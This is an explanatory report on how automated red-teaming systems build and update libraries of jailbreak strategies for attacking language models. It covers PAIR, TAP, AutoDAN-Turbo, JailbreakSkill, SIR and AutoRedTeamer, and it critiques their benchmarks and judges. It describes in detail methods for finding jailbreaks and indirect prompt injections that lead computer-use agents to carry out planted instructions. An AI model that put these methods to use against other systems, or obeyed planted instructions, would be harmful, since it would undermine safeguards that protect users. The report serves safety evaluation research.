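# Continual learning in automated red-teaming: keeping an attack library current as target models change

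## What is an attack library, and why does it have to keep learning?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an outsider does. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to refuse harmful requests. A red team usually looks for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. At first, people did most of this work by hand, which is slow, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *HarmBench* that manual testing cannot cover the range of situations a model will encounter. Automated red-teaming uses a second AI system to search for jailbreaks.

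An attack library is a collection of reusable attack methods that an automated red-teaming system keeps from its searches. The methods are stored as text or code, outside the neural network that writes the attacks, and the system consults them when it faces a new harmful request or a new model. Papers call the individual items strategies, skills or memory units; this report calls them all entries. Most of the work dates from 2024 or later, but it faces the old machine learning problem of taking in new knowledge without losing what was already there.

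### One loop, many attempts

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop called PAIR, for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, and most systems in this field run some version of it. The loop starts with a goal, which is a harmful request, taken from a test set, that a model should refuse. An attacker model writes a prompt meant to achieve the goal, and the target model, the one under test, responds. A judge, which is another model or a classifier, decides whether the response fulfils the goal. The search stops if it does; otherwise, the attacker receives the prompt, the response and the score, and tries again. The record of these attempts is the attack log. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so the target has no access to the log. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's internals, so the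 loop works on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

Each call to the target costs money and takes time, so experimenters set a query budget, a maximum number of calls per goal. By default, PAIR runs 30 parallel conversations of up to three rounds each, or at most 90 calls. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals for which at least one attempt within the budget succeeds. ASR@10 is the ASR with a budget of ten calls.

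An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless we know how many attempts were allowed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where the chance rises to about 60% over 90 attempts, though each attempt still has only a 1% chance. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent, but the arithmetic shows how much of a high ASR can come from repeated attempts alone. In the same study, one attack's ASR was 32 percentage points higher than another's on Vicuna, a small open model, but 50 points lower after the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

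The choice of judge matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language. The attack success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only looked for stock phrases of refusal, but 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Chao and colleagues had earlier compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts. GPT-4 agreed with the humans most often (88%, against 76% for a classifier called Llama Guard), but they chose Llama Guard because it wrongly reported success in only 7% of the harmless cases, against GPT-4's 16%. In an attack library, a false success can be stored and steer later attacks.

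Three test sets supply most of the goals. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes 500 harmful instructions, though the set in common use has 520. Many experiments use a subset of 50 without near-duplicates because the full set is repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions. HarmBench has 400 text goals, which are relevant to attackers that write prompts, and 110 goals that involve images.

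StrongREJECT, built by Souly and colleagues, is a set of 313 goals in six categories, all of which leading models refused when asked directly. It also includes a stricter judge, which gives a refusal zero and any other response the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it is, each rescaled to 0–1. On 1,361 responses with human labels, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated attacks by 0.48 on that scale, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.01.

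Papers also use different denominators for ASR, so a figure of 90% can reflect quite different results in two papers. Mazeika and colleagues divide by the number of test cases, meaning individual attack prompts, while other work divides by the number of prompts in a finished collection.

### From a blank page to a memory

PAIR and its best-known successor, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), introduced by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues in *Tree of Attacks* (2023), both start every goal with an empty conversation history. TAP improves the search within each goal. The attacker writes several variations at once, an evaluator discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and only the best-scoring survivors go into the next round. PAIR is equivalent to TAP with a single branch and no pruning. On the AdvBench subset, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 on 90% of goals with an average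 of 28.8 calls, compared with 60% and 37.7 calls for the best earlier method. Its ASR on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% without branching, while the version without pruning stayed within 12 points of the full method's success rate but used nearly twice as many calls.

PAIR and TAP carry nothing over from one goal to the next. If appeals to authority turn out to work on a model during the third goal, both methods still start from scratch on the fourth and may use most of their budget rediscovering this.

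*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps an archive of attack prompts in a grid, with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. In each round, the system takes a prompt from one cell, has a language model rework it to fit another cell, and sends the new prompt to the target. A judge compares the response with the one produced by the prompt already in that cell, and the prompt that drew the more unsafe response stays. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive worked against each of two Llama models. A variant that ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch did worse, and so did one that only reworked prompts within their own cell. Old successes evidently helped the system find new ones in other categories.

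The archive, though, holds finished prompts, each selected for how well it worked against one particular target. In *RedAgent*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stored methods instead. Their system's Skill Memory has two parts. The long-term part holds descriptions of known strategies together with past successes, each tagged with the goal type, the strategy and the features that seemed to make it work. The short-term part holds the last few attempts, their scores and a written reflection on what to improve. A planning model reads both before choosing the next move. Xu and colleagues report success on most models for over 90% of goals within five calls, about half as many as earlier methods needed. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives the query budget as 60 in one place and 40 in another.

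RedAgent started with strategies that people had collected. In the same year, *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) started with an empty library, which an agent filled from its own attack logs. Later systems have built on one of these two starting points. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) draws its first entries from research papers, code repositories and web pages, while the system in *Agent Against Agent* (2026) revises its library after every run, so the library grows with each new target. The main alternative is a trained attacker, which stores its experience in its weights. According to *Agent Against Agent*, such attackers often transfer poorly between targets, which makes them expensive to use on commercial models.

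### What changes around a library

A library that was complete on Monday would still go out of date, because three things around it move, and they move independently.

The target changes when a developer retrains or replaces a model. This matters because models share only some of their weak spots. Xu and colleagues found that one strategy, misrepresentation, accounted for 58.7% of the successful attacks on a version of GPT-4 and 37.2% of those on Gemini Pro, with larger differences among lower-ranked strategies. An older method that reworks human-written templates did well against Vicuna and Gemini Pro but failed on every goal against a Claude model. Xu and colleagues attributed its successes to developers not yet having blocked the popular templates. These results compare different models at one moment, but the same problem arises when a new version of a model replaces an old one.

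Goals change too. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* warned that AdvBench might need adjusting as developers revise what their models should refuse. The form of the goals also changes. AdvBench consists of short, self-contained instructions, but HarmBench added 100 goals that come with a passage of context, and RedAgent generated its own goals to suit each of 60 custom chatbots, such as coding assistants. A library entry that has worked well on short instructions may never have been tested on these other kinds of goals.

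Meanwhile, the number of known attacks keeps growing. *RedDarwin* (2026) starts its library from 47 published methods in ten categories, the earliest from August 2023. One of these methods is PAIR, which was a complete red-teaming system in 2023. A library last updated in early 2024, for example, would test new models only with attacks known by then.

### Continual learning and forgetting

Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, is the task of learning from a sequence of data or problems without starting over each time. Its central obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new data. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. A network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Training on a new task adjusts those weights to reduce errors on that task, and nothing in the procedure preserves the values that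 the old tasks depended on.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of network attacks on four batches of traffic in sequence, with new types of attack in the later batches. Plain sequential training left the detector with an overall accuracy of 0.52%.

Preventing a network from changing would stop it from forgetting, but also from learning. Researchers call this tension between preserving old knowledge (stability) and taking in new knowledge (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma. The standard remedies balance the two differently.

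Replay saves a small sample of old examples and mixes them into every new round of training, so the network keeps training on what it learned before. It needs storage, and somebody has to choose which examples to keep.

Another approach penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic Weight Consolidation, the best-known version, estimates each weight's importance and adds a penalty to the training objective when an important weight drifts from its old value. Unimportant weights can still change freely, but fewer of them remain as tasks accumulate.

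A designer can also add new parameters for each new task and leave the old ones unchanged. This protects old knowledge well, but the network grows with each task and needs some way to pick the right part for each input.

In the intrusion-detection experiment, Elastic Weight Consolidation raised accuracy only to 0.0324, while replay with a balanced sample reached 0.9994. This result comes from one dataset, and the winning method is the paper's own. Replay also carries a risk, because every later update reuses the stored sample, including any errors in it. When the researchers deliberately falsified labels in that sample in the same experiment, with a budget of 1%, accuracy fell to 0.0053.

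### How a library loses what it holds

An attack library avoids catastrophic forgetting because adding an entry changes no weights and leaves the earlier entries as they were. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, notes that people can also inspect an external store and, in principle, undo a bad change, whereas an edit to a network's weights leaves no record of what it overwrote. However, each query takes more computation, since the system has to search the store and read what it finds.

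But a system can stop using knowledge even when none of its weights change. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that moving memory outside the network changes the stability–plasticity dilemma but doesn't resolve it. In attack libraries, this loss of knowledge takes four forms.

The simplest way to lose an attack is to delete it, and a library with limited room has to delete some. Rainbow Teaming does this constantly, because each cell in its grid holds only one prompt and the loser of each comparison is deleted. Prompts are compared only on the current target, so if a deleted prompt would have worked on the next target, it will no longer be there to test.

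Faulty merging is harder to notice. Libraries collect near-duplicates, and a maintenance step that summarises or combines them can remove the detail that made one of them work. Two entries with similar wording may succeed against different models, and a merged version may fail against both.

An attack library can also fail at retrieval. An attacker model reads only a handful of entries at a time, so it won't see an intact entry that the search ranks too low. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism on travel-planning agents that could retrieve three memories per decision. Adding harmless extra memories had limited effects, but adding repeated or conflicting memories about the same matter sharply reduced the agents' ability to act on a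 valid update. Sometimes the added memories pushed the right one out of the top three, and sometimes the agent retrieved the right one but followed a competing memory anyway. The study did not test attack libraries, but a library full of variations on role-play looks much more like the condition with repeated or conflicting memories.

The last form is the outdated success record. An entry usually carries a score measured on a particular target. When the developer patches the weakness the entry exploits, its text remains correct but its score becomes wrong, so the attacker keeps wasting queries on a method that no longer works. Conversely, an entry that failed against last year's model may work on this year's, but its poor record keeps the attacker from trying it. Only new attempts against the current target can correct either error, and they use the same query budget as the search for new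 attacks.

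## How does an agent turn attack logs into reusable strategies?

An attack log contains prompts, responses and scores, but not the methods behind them. If one prompt scores 2 and another for the same goal scores 7, the agent has to work out what made the difference, describe it in general terms and store it in the library where a later search will find it. Some systems compare a better attempt with a worse one and store the difference. Others examine failed attempts and write a new entry to get past whatever stopped them.

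### From two records to one entry

AutoDAN-Turbo learns from improvements. Liu and colleagues add a summariser to the usual attacker, target and judge. The summariser is a language model that reads the log and writes library entries. In their main experiments, one model acts as both attacker and summariser, and the judge is always Gemma-1.1-7B-it, a small open model from Google.

The library starts empty, so the system first runs a warm-up stage to produce a log of every attack attempt. It works through 50 goals from the PAIR experiments, and the attacker's instructions don't specify a method. The search on a goal ends when an attempt scores above 8.5 or after 150 attempts.

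The system then draws two records at random from the same goal's log. If one scored higher, the summariser receives both and describes what the higher-scoring prompt did differently. The resulting entry has a name, a short definition and the higher-scoring prompt as an example. To limit duplicates, the summariser also receives the names and definitions of existing entries, with an instruction not to repeat them. Liu and colleagues say one score must be higher, but their pseudocode also accepts a tie, which would add an entry based on a prompt that scored no better than the other.

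After the warm-up, the system makes five passes through HarmBench's 400 text goals, with the same limits on each search. That allows up to 300,000 calls to the target (400 × 5 × 150), though many searches end early because an attack succeeds. During these passes, the attacker receives entries from the library, and the summariser compares each attempt with the one just before it instead of comparing a random pair, so new entries can refine or combine old ones. The finished libraries held only 56 or 73 entries, depending on the attacker model. For the final tests, Liu and colleagues froze the library and switched the summariser off.

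### Finding an entry again

Each entry needs a key, the piece of information that the system searches by. AutoDAN-Turbo uses the target's response to the lower-scoring prompt as the key, rather than the goal of the attack. An embedding model converts this response into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system also stores both prompts and the score gain, the difference between their scores. If the target later gives a similar response, whatever improved on that response before may do so again.

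On the first attempt at a goal, the attacker has no earlier response to search with, so it works without the library. From the second attempt on, the system embeds the latest response, finds the 2k entries with the most similar keys, sorts those by score gain and keeps the top k.

In a made-up example, k is 3 and the library holds eight entries. After the target refuses, the system compares the refusal with every key.

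| Entry | Similarity to the latest response | Score gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.88 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.83 | 3.0 |
| E | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| F | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| G | 0.52 | 6.5 |
| H | 0.40 | 5.5 |

The six nearest entries are A to F, so G and H drop out despite having the largest gains. Sorting the six by gain puts B, D and E on top. Entry A has the best-matching key, but it drops out because its gain is too small.

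The largest gain among the k entries determines what the attacker receives. If it is above 5, the attacker gets only that entry and an instruction to use it. If it is between 2 and 5, the attacker gets every entry in that range and may combine them. If it is below 2, the system passes the entries on as methods to avoid and asks for a new one. In the example, the largest gain is 4.0, so the attacker gets B, D and E. If G's similarity had been 0.80, G would have replaced F among the six nearest, and the attacker would have received only G.

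A large score gain doesn't always mean that an attack succeeded. An entry that raised a score from 1 to 6.5 has a gain of 5.5, enough for the system to recommend it on its own, even though the attempt ended well below the success threshold of 8.5. Another entry might have raised a score from 7.5 to 9, which counts as a success, but the system would never recommend it because its gain is only 1.5. Using responses as keys reduces this problem, because similar responses should have similar scores, so the system mostly compares entries that started from about the same score. However, the thresholds stay at 5 and 2 whatever the starting score.

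### Is the difference between two prompts a strategy?

Liu and colleagues define a strategy as text that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt. Comparing two records can't establish that the text caused the higher score, because two prompts for the same goal may differ in length, tone, order and framing, and the summariser has to choose which difference to name. A proper test would add only that element to the lower-scoring prompt and run it again.

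Comparing consecutive attempts leaves somewhat fewer differences that could explain an improvement. But the attacker has usually just received one or more library entries, so the improvement may come from an old entry, better wording or a new idea. The summariser is told not to repeat existing entries, which biases it towards calling the improvement a new idea.

The judge's errors can also make a prompt look like an improvement when it isn't. Liu and colleagues switched off random variation in the models' outputs, so the judge should give the same response the same score every time, but it can still give different scores to two equally harmful responses. If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. About one in six pairs of equally good prompts would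 then show a gap of 2 points or more. The system would store the higher-scoring prompt as an improvement, with a gain large enough for a recommendation. Sorting by gain makes this worse because it favours the entries that benefited most from the judge's errors.

An agent can also mistake a lucky success for a reusable strategy. A prompt may succeed for reasons peculiar to one goal, but its library entry will look the same as one that would work on fifty goals. AutoDAN-Turbo stores an entry after a single comparison, and none of the three algorithms in Liu and colleagues' paper lowers the entry's gain when later attempts with it fail.

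Even so, the library is clearly useful. With the frozen library, successful attacks took 6.72 calls on average, against 52.56 for PAIR and 51.70 for TAP. These averages exclude failed searches and the calls spent building the library. The test also used the same HarmBench goals that were used to build the library, so some stored examples may have been prompts for the goals being tested. But the attack success rate fell by less than 4% on goals from other collections, which suggests that reusing old prompts on old goals explains little of the result.

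One possible reason is that an entry can work even when its definition is wrong. The attacker receives both the definition and the example and is instructed to imitate the example, so it may copy whatever worked without identifying it. A wrong definition would do more harm when the attacker has to adapt the method to an unfamiliar goal or combine it with another method.

### Learning tactics and wording separately

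Part of the difficulty is separating an attack's method from its wording. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally*, built an agent called GALA that learns the two separately. GALA attacks through conversations of up to five turns, and its target sees the earlier turns, unlike the targets in PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. It starts with six tactics from a human-compiled taxonomy.

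After a successful attack, GALA reviews the whole conversation and may add a new tactic. It also updates a guide that matches types of goal, such as code generation or privacy violations, to the tactics that have worked on them. After a failed attack, it looks for problems in the wording and writes advice for the next attempt at the same goal. It doesn't reuse this advice for other goals because Chen and colleagues expected that long-term memory of wording could do more harm than good.

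In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 goals and one retry allowed after a failed attempt, GALA succeeded on 80% of the goals without learning, 83% with either of the two kinds of learning alone, and 87% with both. A difference of three goals could easily be chance, and even seven is fairly weak evidence.

The choice of attacker model made a much larger difference. When Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-72B with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, the success rate on the same target fell from 87% to 51%. The weaker model tended to write prompts that revealed the goal, even when it had picked a suitable tactic. It also sometimes mistook partial compliance for refusal, and an agent that misreads its log like this will draw the wrong lessons from it.

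The same experiments give a rough idea of how often an agent learns from a false success. GALA's attacker decides whether it has achieved the goal, and a separate judge scores the result only after the run. With unlimited retries, the agent keeps trying until the attacker declares success, yet the judge accepted only 91% of the results. Any of the 9% it rejected could have added a tactic or changed the guide.

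Some of the lessons also lack substance. For example, Chen and colleagues present Direct Language Amplification as an entirely new tactic. Its definition mostly describes the tone of the harmful output, with little about why the target complied.

### Building new entries from failures

Failed attacks are common against well-defended models, and several together may show a pattern, though they give an agent no working prompt to copy. *JailbreakSkill*, published in August 2026, uses failed attacks as its main source of new library entries.

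Each entry in the library is a procedure built around an instruction file, which gives the procedure's name, when to use it and the steps for rewriting a goal. Some entries also include scripts or reference material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plans, analyses failures and writes new entries. When the rewriting needs a language model, a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, follows the steps, so the instructions have to be explicit enough for a small model to carry out.

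The system first tries up to ten of its 16 starting entries on each goal, in an order that depends on past results. If none succeeds, it saves the goal, the entries tried, the prompts, the responses and the scores in a failure memory. It finishes this stage on the whole test set before it writes anything new.

It then groups the unsolved goals by risk category and takes one category at a time. Before writing a new entry, it tries the ones it has already written for other categories. If goals remain unsolved, a failure-analysis step looks for patterns across the group, so that a single odd refusal doesn't determine the diagnosis. The planning model can then refine an existing entry, combine several, or write a new one for a failure that the library doesn't cover.

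The system then tests the candidate on the category's unsolved goals and adds it to the library if it solves at least one. It removes solved goals from the failure memory and repeats the cycle until no goals remain or the budget runs out. In the experiments, the system could try up to 20 of these new entries on each unsolved goal. The version numbers in the names of seven successful entries go as high as 7, which suggests that some went through many revisions.

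AutoDAN-Turbo observes an improvement and then writes an entry to explain it, whereas JailbreakSkill writes the entry first and then tests whether it can produce a successful attack. This order partly solves the problem of knowing what caused a success, because the written procedure produced the prompt that worked.

However, one success is weak evidence that a candidate works. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, the chance that a useless candidate gets at least one false success on ten unsolved goals is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With 50 goals, it is about 64%. Useless entries are therefore most likely to be added where the library has the most unsolved goals. *JailbreakSkill* reduces this risk by counting only the judge's top score, 5 out of 5, as a success. But it tests each entry on the same goals it used for the diagnosis, so an entry can pass by fitting one of them closely.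 Requiring a second success on a goal not used in the diagnosis would be a better check.

Extra attempts can also raise the success rate without any learning. Ten calls can't cover all 16 entries, so some goals may be in the failure memory only because the search stopped too soon. The reported gain of 17.5 percentage points on AdvBench compares success within 30 calls with success within ten, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new entries.

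### Principles from failed attacks on computer-use agents

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also learns from failures, but its targets are computer-use agents, which are AI agents that read a screen and operate a computer through its mouse, keyboard and terminal. The attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read while working for someone else. In these experiments, the instructions are in a forum comment, and the user has asked for help with a harmless task.

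An attack counts as a success only if the agent carries out the planted instruction and completes the user's task. A program checks both afterwards by inspecting the computer's files, services and permissions. Because no language model grades the attacks, the success record avoids one of the main weaknesses of the libraries described above.

SIR stores principles, short pieces of advice in plain language. It starts with 11 human-written principles, seven about the content of the planted text and four about its presentation and placement. For each case, the attacker model selects a few principles and writes a new injection based on them. If the attack fails, an analyser receives a summary of the run in about 650 tokens (word fragments). The summary contains the planted text, the reasoning the agent gave when it first responded, important events such as error messages, and the agent's final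 action.

The analyser identifies what blocked the attack, such as distrust of the source. It then proposes one or more principles for getting past that defence, each with a name, a diagnosis, guidance for the attacker and an example. The system removes near-duplicates, keeps a fixed number of top-ranked principles and makes them available to all cases from the next attempt on. A case ends at its first success or after ten attempts.

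SIR has no admission test like the one in JailbreakSkill. Xiong and colleagues treat new principles as candidates and judge them by the results of later attacks, while the analyser ranks its proposals by their predicted effectiveness. The program that checks the computer can confirm that an attack failed, but not the analyser's explanation of why. That explanation rests partly on the agent's account of its refusal, which may not be the real reason. Some failures don't involve a refusal, such as when an agent follows the planted instruction but then fails to complete the user's task.

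Xiong and colleagues tested 50 cases on each of three agents. The table shows the share of cases in which an attack succeeded. Both versions of SIR had up to ten attempts per case. The fixed injection came from an existing benchmark and used the same template every time.

| Target | Fixed injection | SIR, starting principles only | SIR, with learning from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
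| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

Learning from failures added ten, seven and ten successes. Both versions had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. But the learning version also had more principles to choose from. A stricter comparison would give the attacker the same number of additional principles, written by a model that hadn't seen the failures.

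Most of the successes came early in the ten rounds. On cases where SIR succeeded, it needed between 1.2 and 3.2 attempts on average, depending on the target. MUZZLE, a method that refines the injection for each case separately, needed between 2.1 and 6.3. We'd expect this from a shared library, since a principle learned on one case is available for the first attempt at the next. The two methods succeeded on different cases, though, so their averages cover different sets.

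The original 50 cases combine only two user tasks with various harmful objectives, so the principles might not have worked on other tasks. To test this, Xiong and colleagues froze the library, switched off the analyser and allowed one attempt at each of 50 new cases with a different user task. Adding the learned principles raised the success rate from 28% to 48% on Claude Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Claude Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These results are better evidence of reusable knowledge than the original gains, although the new cases came from the same benchmark and again used forum comments. Two principles learned on Opus 4.6 also raised the success rate against the other two agents by 4 to 10 percentage points when the attacker received them one at a time.

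### Text, procedure or principle

The four systems differ in what they store and in how much evidence they require before storing it.

| System | What an entry contains | Source | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Name, definition and full example prompt | A pair of attempts with different scores | One score gain |
| GALA | Tactic with examples, plus a guide to which tactics suit which goals | Successful conversations | The attacker's own verdict |
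| JailbreakSkill | Procedure with conditions for its use | Groups of unsolved goals | At least one new success |
| SIR | Diagnosis, advice and a short example | Failed runs | None before storage |

Stored text keeps the exact wording that worked, including details the summariser missed. It is useful when the same situation comes up again, but each entry covers only one prompt, which a developer may later train the target to refuse.

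A procedure generates a new prompt for each goal, so it doesn't depend on any single wording. Procedures are also the easiest kind of entry to test, because the system can run the same steps on many goals and record the results. *JailbreakSkill* tested each of its 16 starting entries this way and found that the one that performed best on average never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AdvBench.

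Principles are the most general, and SIR's results on new tasks suggest that this helps. They also leave the most work to the attacker model, which has to turn them into a specific attack and usually applies several at once. If the attack fails, the log doesn't show whether a principle was wrong or the attacker applied it badly. GALA's weaker attacker often had a suitable tactic but failed because it worded the attack badly, so marking down the tactic would have penalized a good library entry.

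## How do newly published attacks get into the library?

The agents in the previous section learn from their own attack logs, but most known jailbreaks come from other people's research. An agent that ignores this research may use thousands of calls to rediscover a method published months earlier. People can add published methods by hand, as Liu and colleagues did with AutoDAN-Turbo, but someone has to read the paper, write the code and check that it works. According to *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), new attacks therefore reach test suites weeks or months after publication.

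### An agent that reads papers

*AutoRedTeamer*, which Zhou, Wu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, has two AI agents. One builds the attack library from published research, and the other uses the library to attack target models.

The library starts with four human-made attacks: PAIR, ArtPrompt (which disguises words), a collection of human-written jailbreaks, and a strong prompt by a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny. The first agent then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for jailbreak research from the past year. It scores each paper for novelty, difference from existing entries, and reported performance.

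For each paper above a threshold, the agent writes a proposal that describes the weakness the attack exploits and how to implement and test the attack. It also writes its own proposals by combining ideas from several papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the proposals into Python code with a common interface, and the system tests each new attack on a subset of HarmBench. If the attack succeeds on fewer than 30% of the goals, the agent fixes or redesigns the code. The system adds attacks that pass to the library.

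Choosing papers by their reported performance is questionable because the agent may favor papers that used lenient judges or large query budgets. The 30% test partly corrects for this by measuring every attack in the same way.

The second agent chooses which attacks to use. For each new goal, it looks up similar past goals and which attacks worked on them, along with each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses. A language model then picks an attack, and can apply several in a row to the same prompt. The memory also records which combinations have succeeded.

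### What the new attacks added

Zhou and colleagues compared AutoRedTeamer with other methods on 240 HarmBench goals. The table shows the results for AutoRedTeamer and AutoDAN-Turbo, with the average number of language model calls per goal.

| Target | AutoRedTeamer ASR | Calls | AutoDAN-Turbo ASR | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 14 | 67% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 16 | 76% | 6 |
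| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% | 9 | 96% | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 12 | 2% | 258 |

Zhou and colleagues claim that AutoRedTeamer achieves a higher attack success rate with less compute on all four targets, but their figures don't support this. AutoDAN-Turbo had a higher success rate than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o, matched it on Mixtral, and used fewer calls per goal on every target except Claude. AutoRedTeamer's most impressive result is on Claude, where no other automated method exceeded 5%. However, Pliny's prompt, which was in AutoRedTeamer's starting library, reached 14% by itself.

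The claim that AutoRedTeamer needs fewer calls depends on the preparation stage, where it used 82 calls to build its library and AutoDAN-Turbo used 60,000. But AutoDAN-Turbo discovers its strategies from scratch, while AutoRedTeamer imports attacks that other researchers had already spent calls developing. Importing a published attack takes far fewer calls than discovering one, which is a good reason to import attacks, but the comparison is weak evidence of which system is better at finding them.

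The 82 calls also suggest that the admission test is small. The main text reports eight new attacks, although the appendix lists 13. If all 82 calls were used to test eight attacks, each attack got about ten calls. An attack tested on ten goals needs three successes to pass. An attack with a true success rate of 15% would pass about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would fail about 17% of the time.

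To measure what the new attacks contributed, Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the library and reran the system on Llama-3.1-70B. The system succeeded on 82% of goals with the full library, 78% with only the agent's additions, and 75% with only the human-made attacks. On 240 goals, adding the agent's attacks to the human-made ones would produce about 17 more successes.

Zhou and colleagues also separately tested the most successful combinations from the memory. The best one, Pliny's prompt with ArtPrompt, succeeded on 83% of the goals, slightly more than the full system, and both parts came from the starting library. This figure is probably a little too high because it is the best result from many combinations. Still, a good pairing of old attacks could match most of what the new ones added on this target.

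The memory made a larger difference. On GPT-4o, the ASR fell from 69% to 43% when the agent chose attacks without the memory, and to 12% when the system chose at random. Random choice did worse than using only ArtPrompt (39%) or only Pliny's prompt (37%), perhaps because badly matched attacks interfere with each other when the system applies them to the same prompt.

### Does the rebuilt attack match the original?

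When a newly coded attack fails AutoRedTeamer's test, either the attack doesn't work on that target or the agent built it wrongly, and a fixed threshold can't show which. Fang and colleagues instead compare each rebuilt attack's result with the one reported in the attack's original paper.

Their system, Jailbreak Foundry, uses three models. A planner reads the paper, including the appendices and any published code, and writes a specification. A coder turns the specification into a program, and an auditor checks the program line by line without running it. The coder and auditor repeat this until the auditor finds no deviation or they reach a fixed number of rounds. The whole process takes 28 minutes on average. Fang and colleagues then run the attack with the paper's target, goals and, where possible, judge, and subtract the published ASR from the new one.

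Across 30 attacks, results averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published figures, but positive and negative differences cancel out in this average. The mean absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it.

If an attack falls more than ten points short, the system has a longer-running agent try to repair it, but it leaves attacks that overshoot by the same amount unchanged. Fang and colleagues repaired six attacks this way and cut their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which raises the mean over all 30 attacks by roughly two points. Four other attacks overshot by more than ten points. The one with the largest overshoot retried more effectively than the original, so the library would hold a stronger attack under the old name. The stronger version may be useful for red-teaming, but it is a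 poor guide to how well the published attack works.

An attack rebuilt from a paper tends to work better when the original researchers also released their code. Fang and colleagues had usable code for 22 attacks and only the paper for the other eight. The attacks rebuilt from papers alone scored about 4.5 points below the published figures on average, and those with code scored about two points above. In a direct test on five attacks, the average attack success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. A simple template gained only 5.3 points from the code, but an elaborate multi-turn attack gained 48.6. Papers often omit default settings and retry rules, which matter most in complicated attacks. AutoRedTeamer's search retrieves abstracts and publication details, so its versions may differ from the originals even more than those rebuilt from full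 papers.

The planner is the most sensitive part. When Fang and colleagues replaced it with a different model, the attack success rate of the same multi-turn attack fell from 100% to 46%. Removing the planner lowered the rate only to 94%. A bad specification from the planner did far more damage than no specification, probably because the coder and auditor both treat it as correct.

Reading the code can't settle the question either. Fang and colleagues manually compared four rebuilt attacks with the original programs and found the core method intact in all of them, yet one had scored 13.5 points above its published ASR. Small differences in settings, message formatting or the target's behaviour can change the result even when the method is the same.

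The choice of target matters more than any of this. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models with the same judge. On GPT-5.1, the average ASR was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. One attack never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but always succeeded on Qwen3-14B. An admission test with a 30% ASR threshold would therefore reject this attack if run on GPT-OSS-120B and accept it if run on Qwen3-14B.

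Automatic import also creates a security risk. A paper or code repository could contain hidden instructions for the agent that reads it, much like the planted forum comments in the SIR experiments. Fang and colleagues list protection against this as future work.

### Breeding new entries from old ones

Even a perfect copy of an attack stops being useful when developers block it. RedDarwin, published in October 2026, therefore starts with executable versions of 47 published attacks and asks a coding agent, Kimi K3, to produce better ones. Each entry includes the attack's whole procedure, such as its search method or the way it conducts a conversation, so the agent can change any part.

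The agent creates candidates by revising one entry while keeping its central idea, combining parts of two entries, or inventing a new attack after looking at the library and earlier results. The system tests each candidate on 50 AdvBench goals against four development targets (Qwen3.7-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna). The agent then reads the full record of these attempts, changes the code and tests it again.

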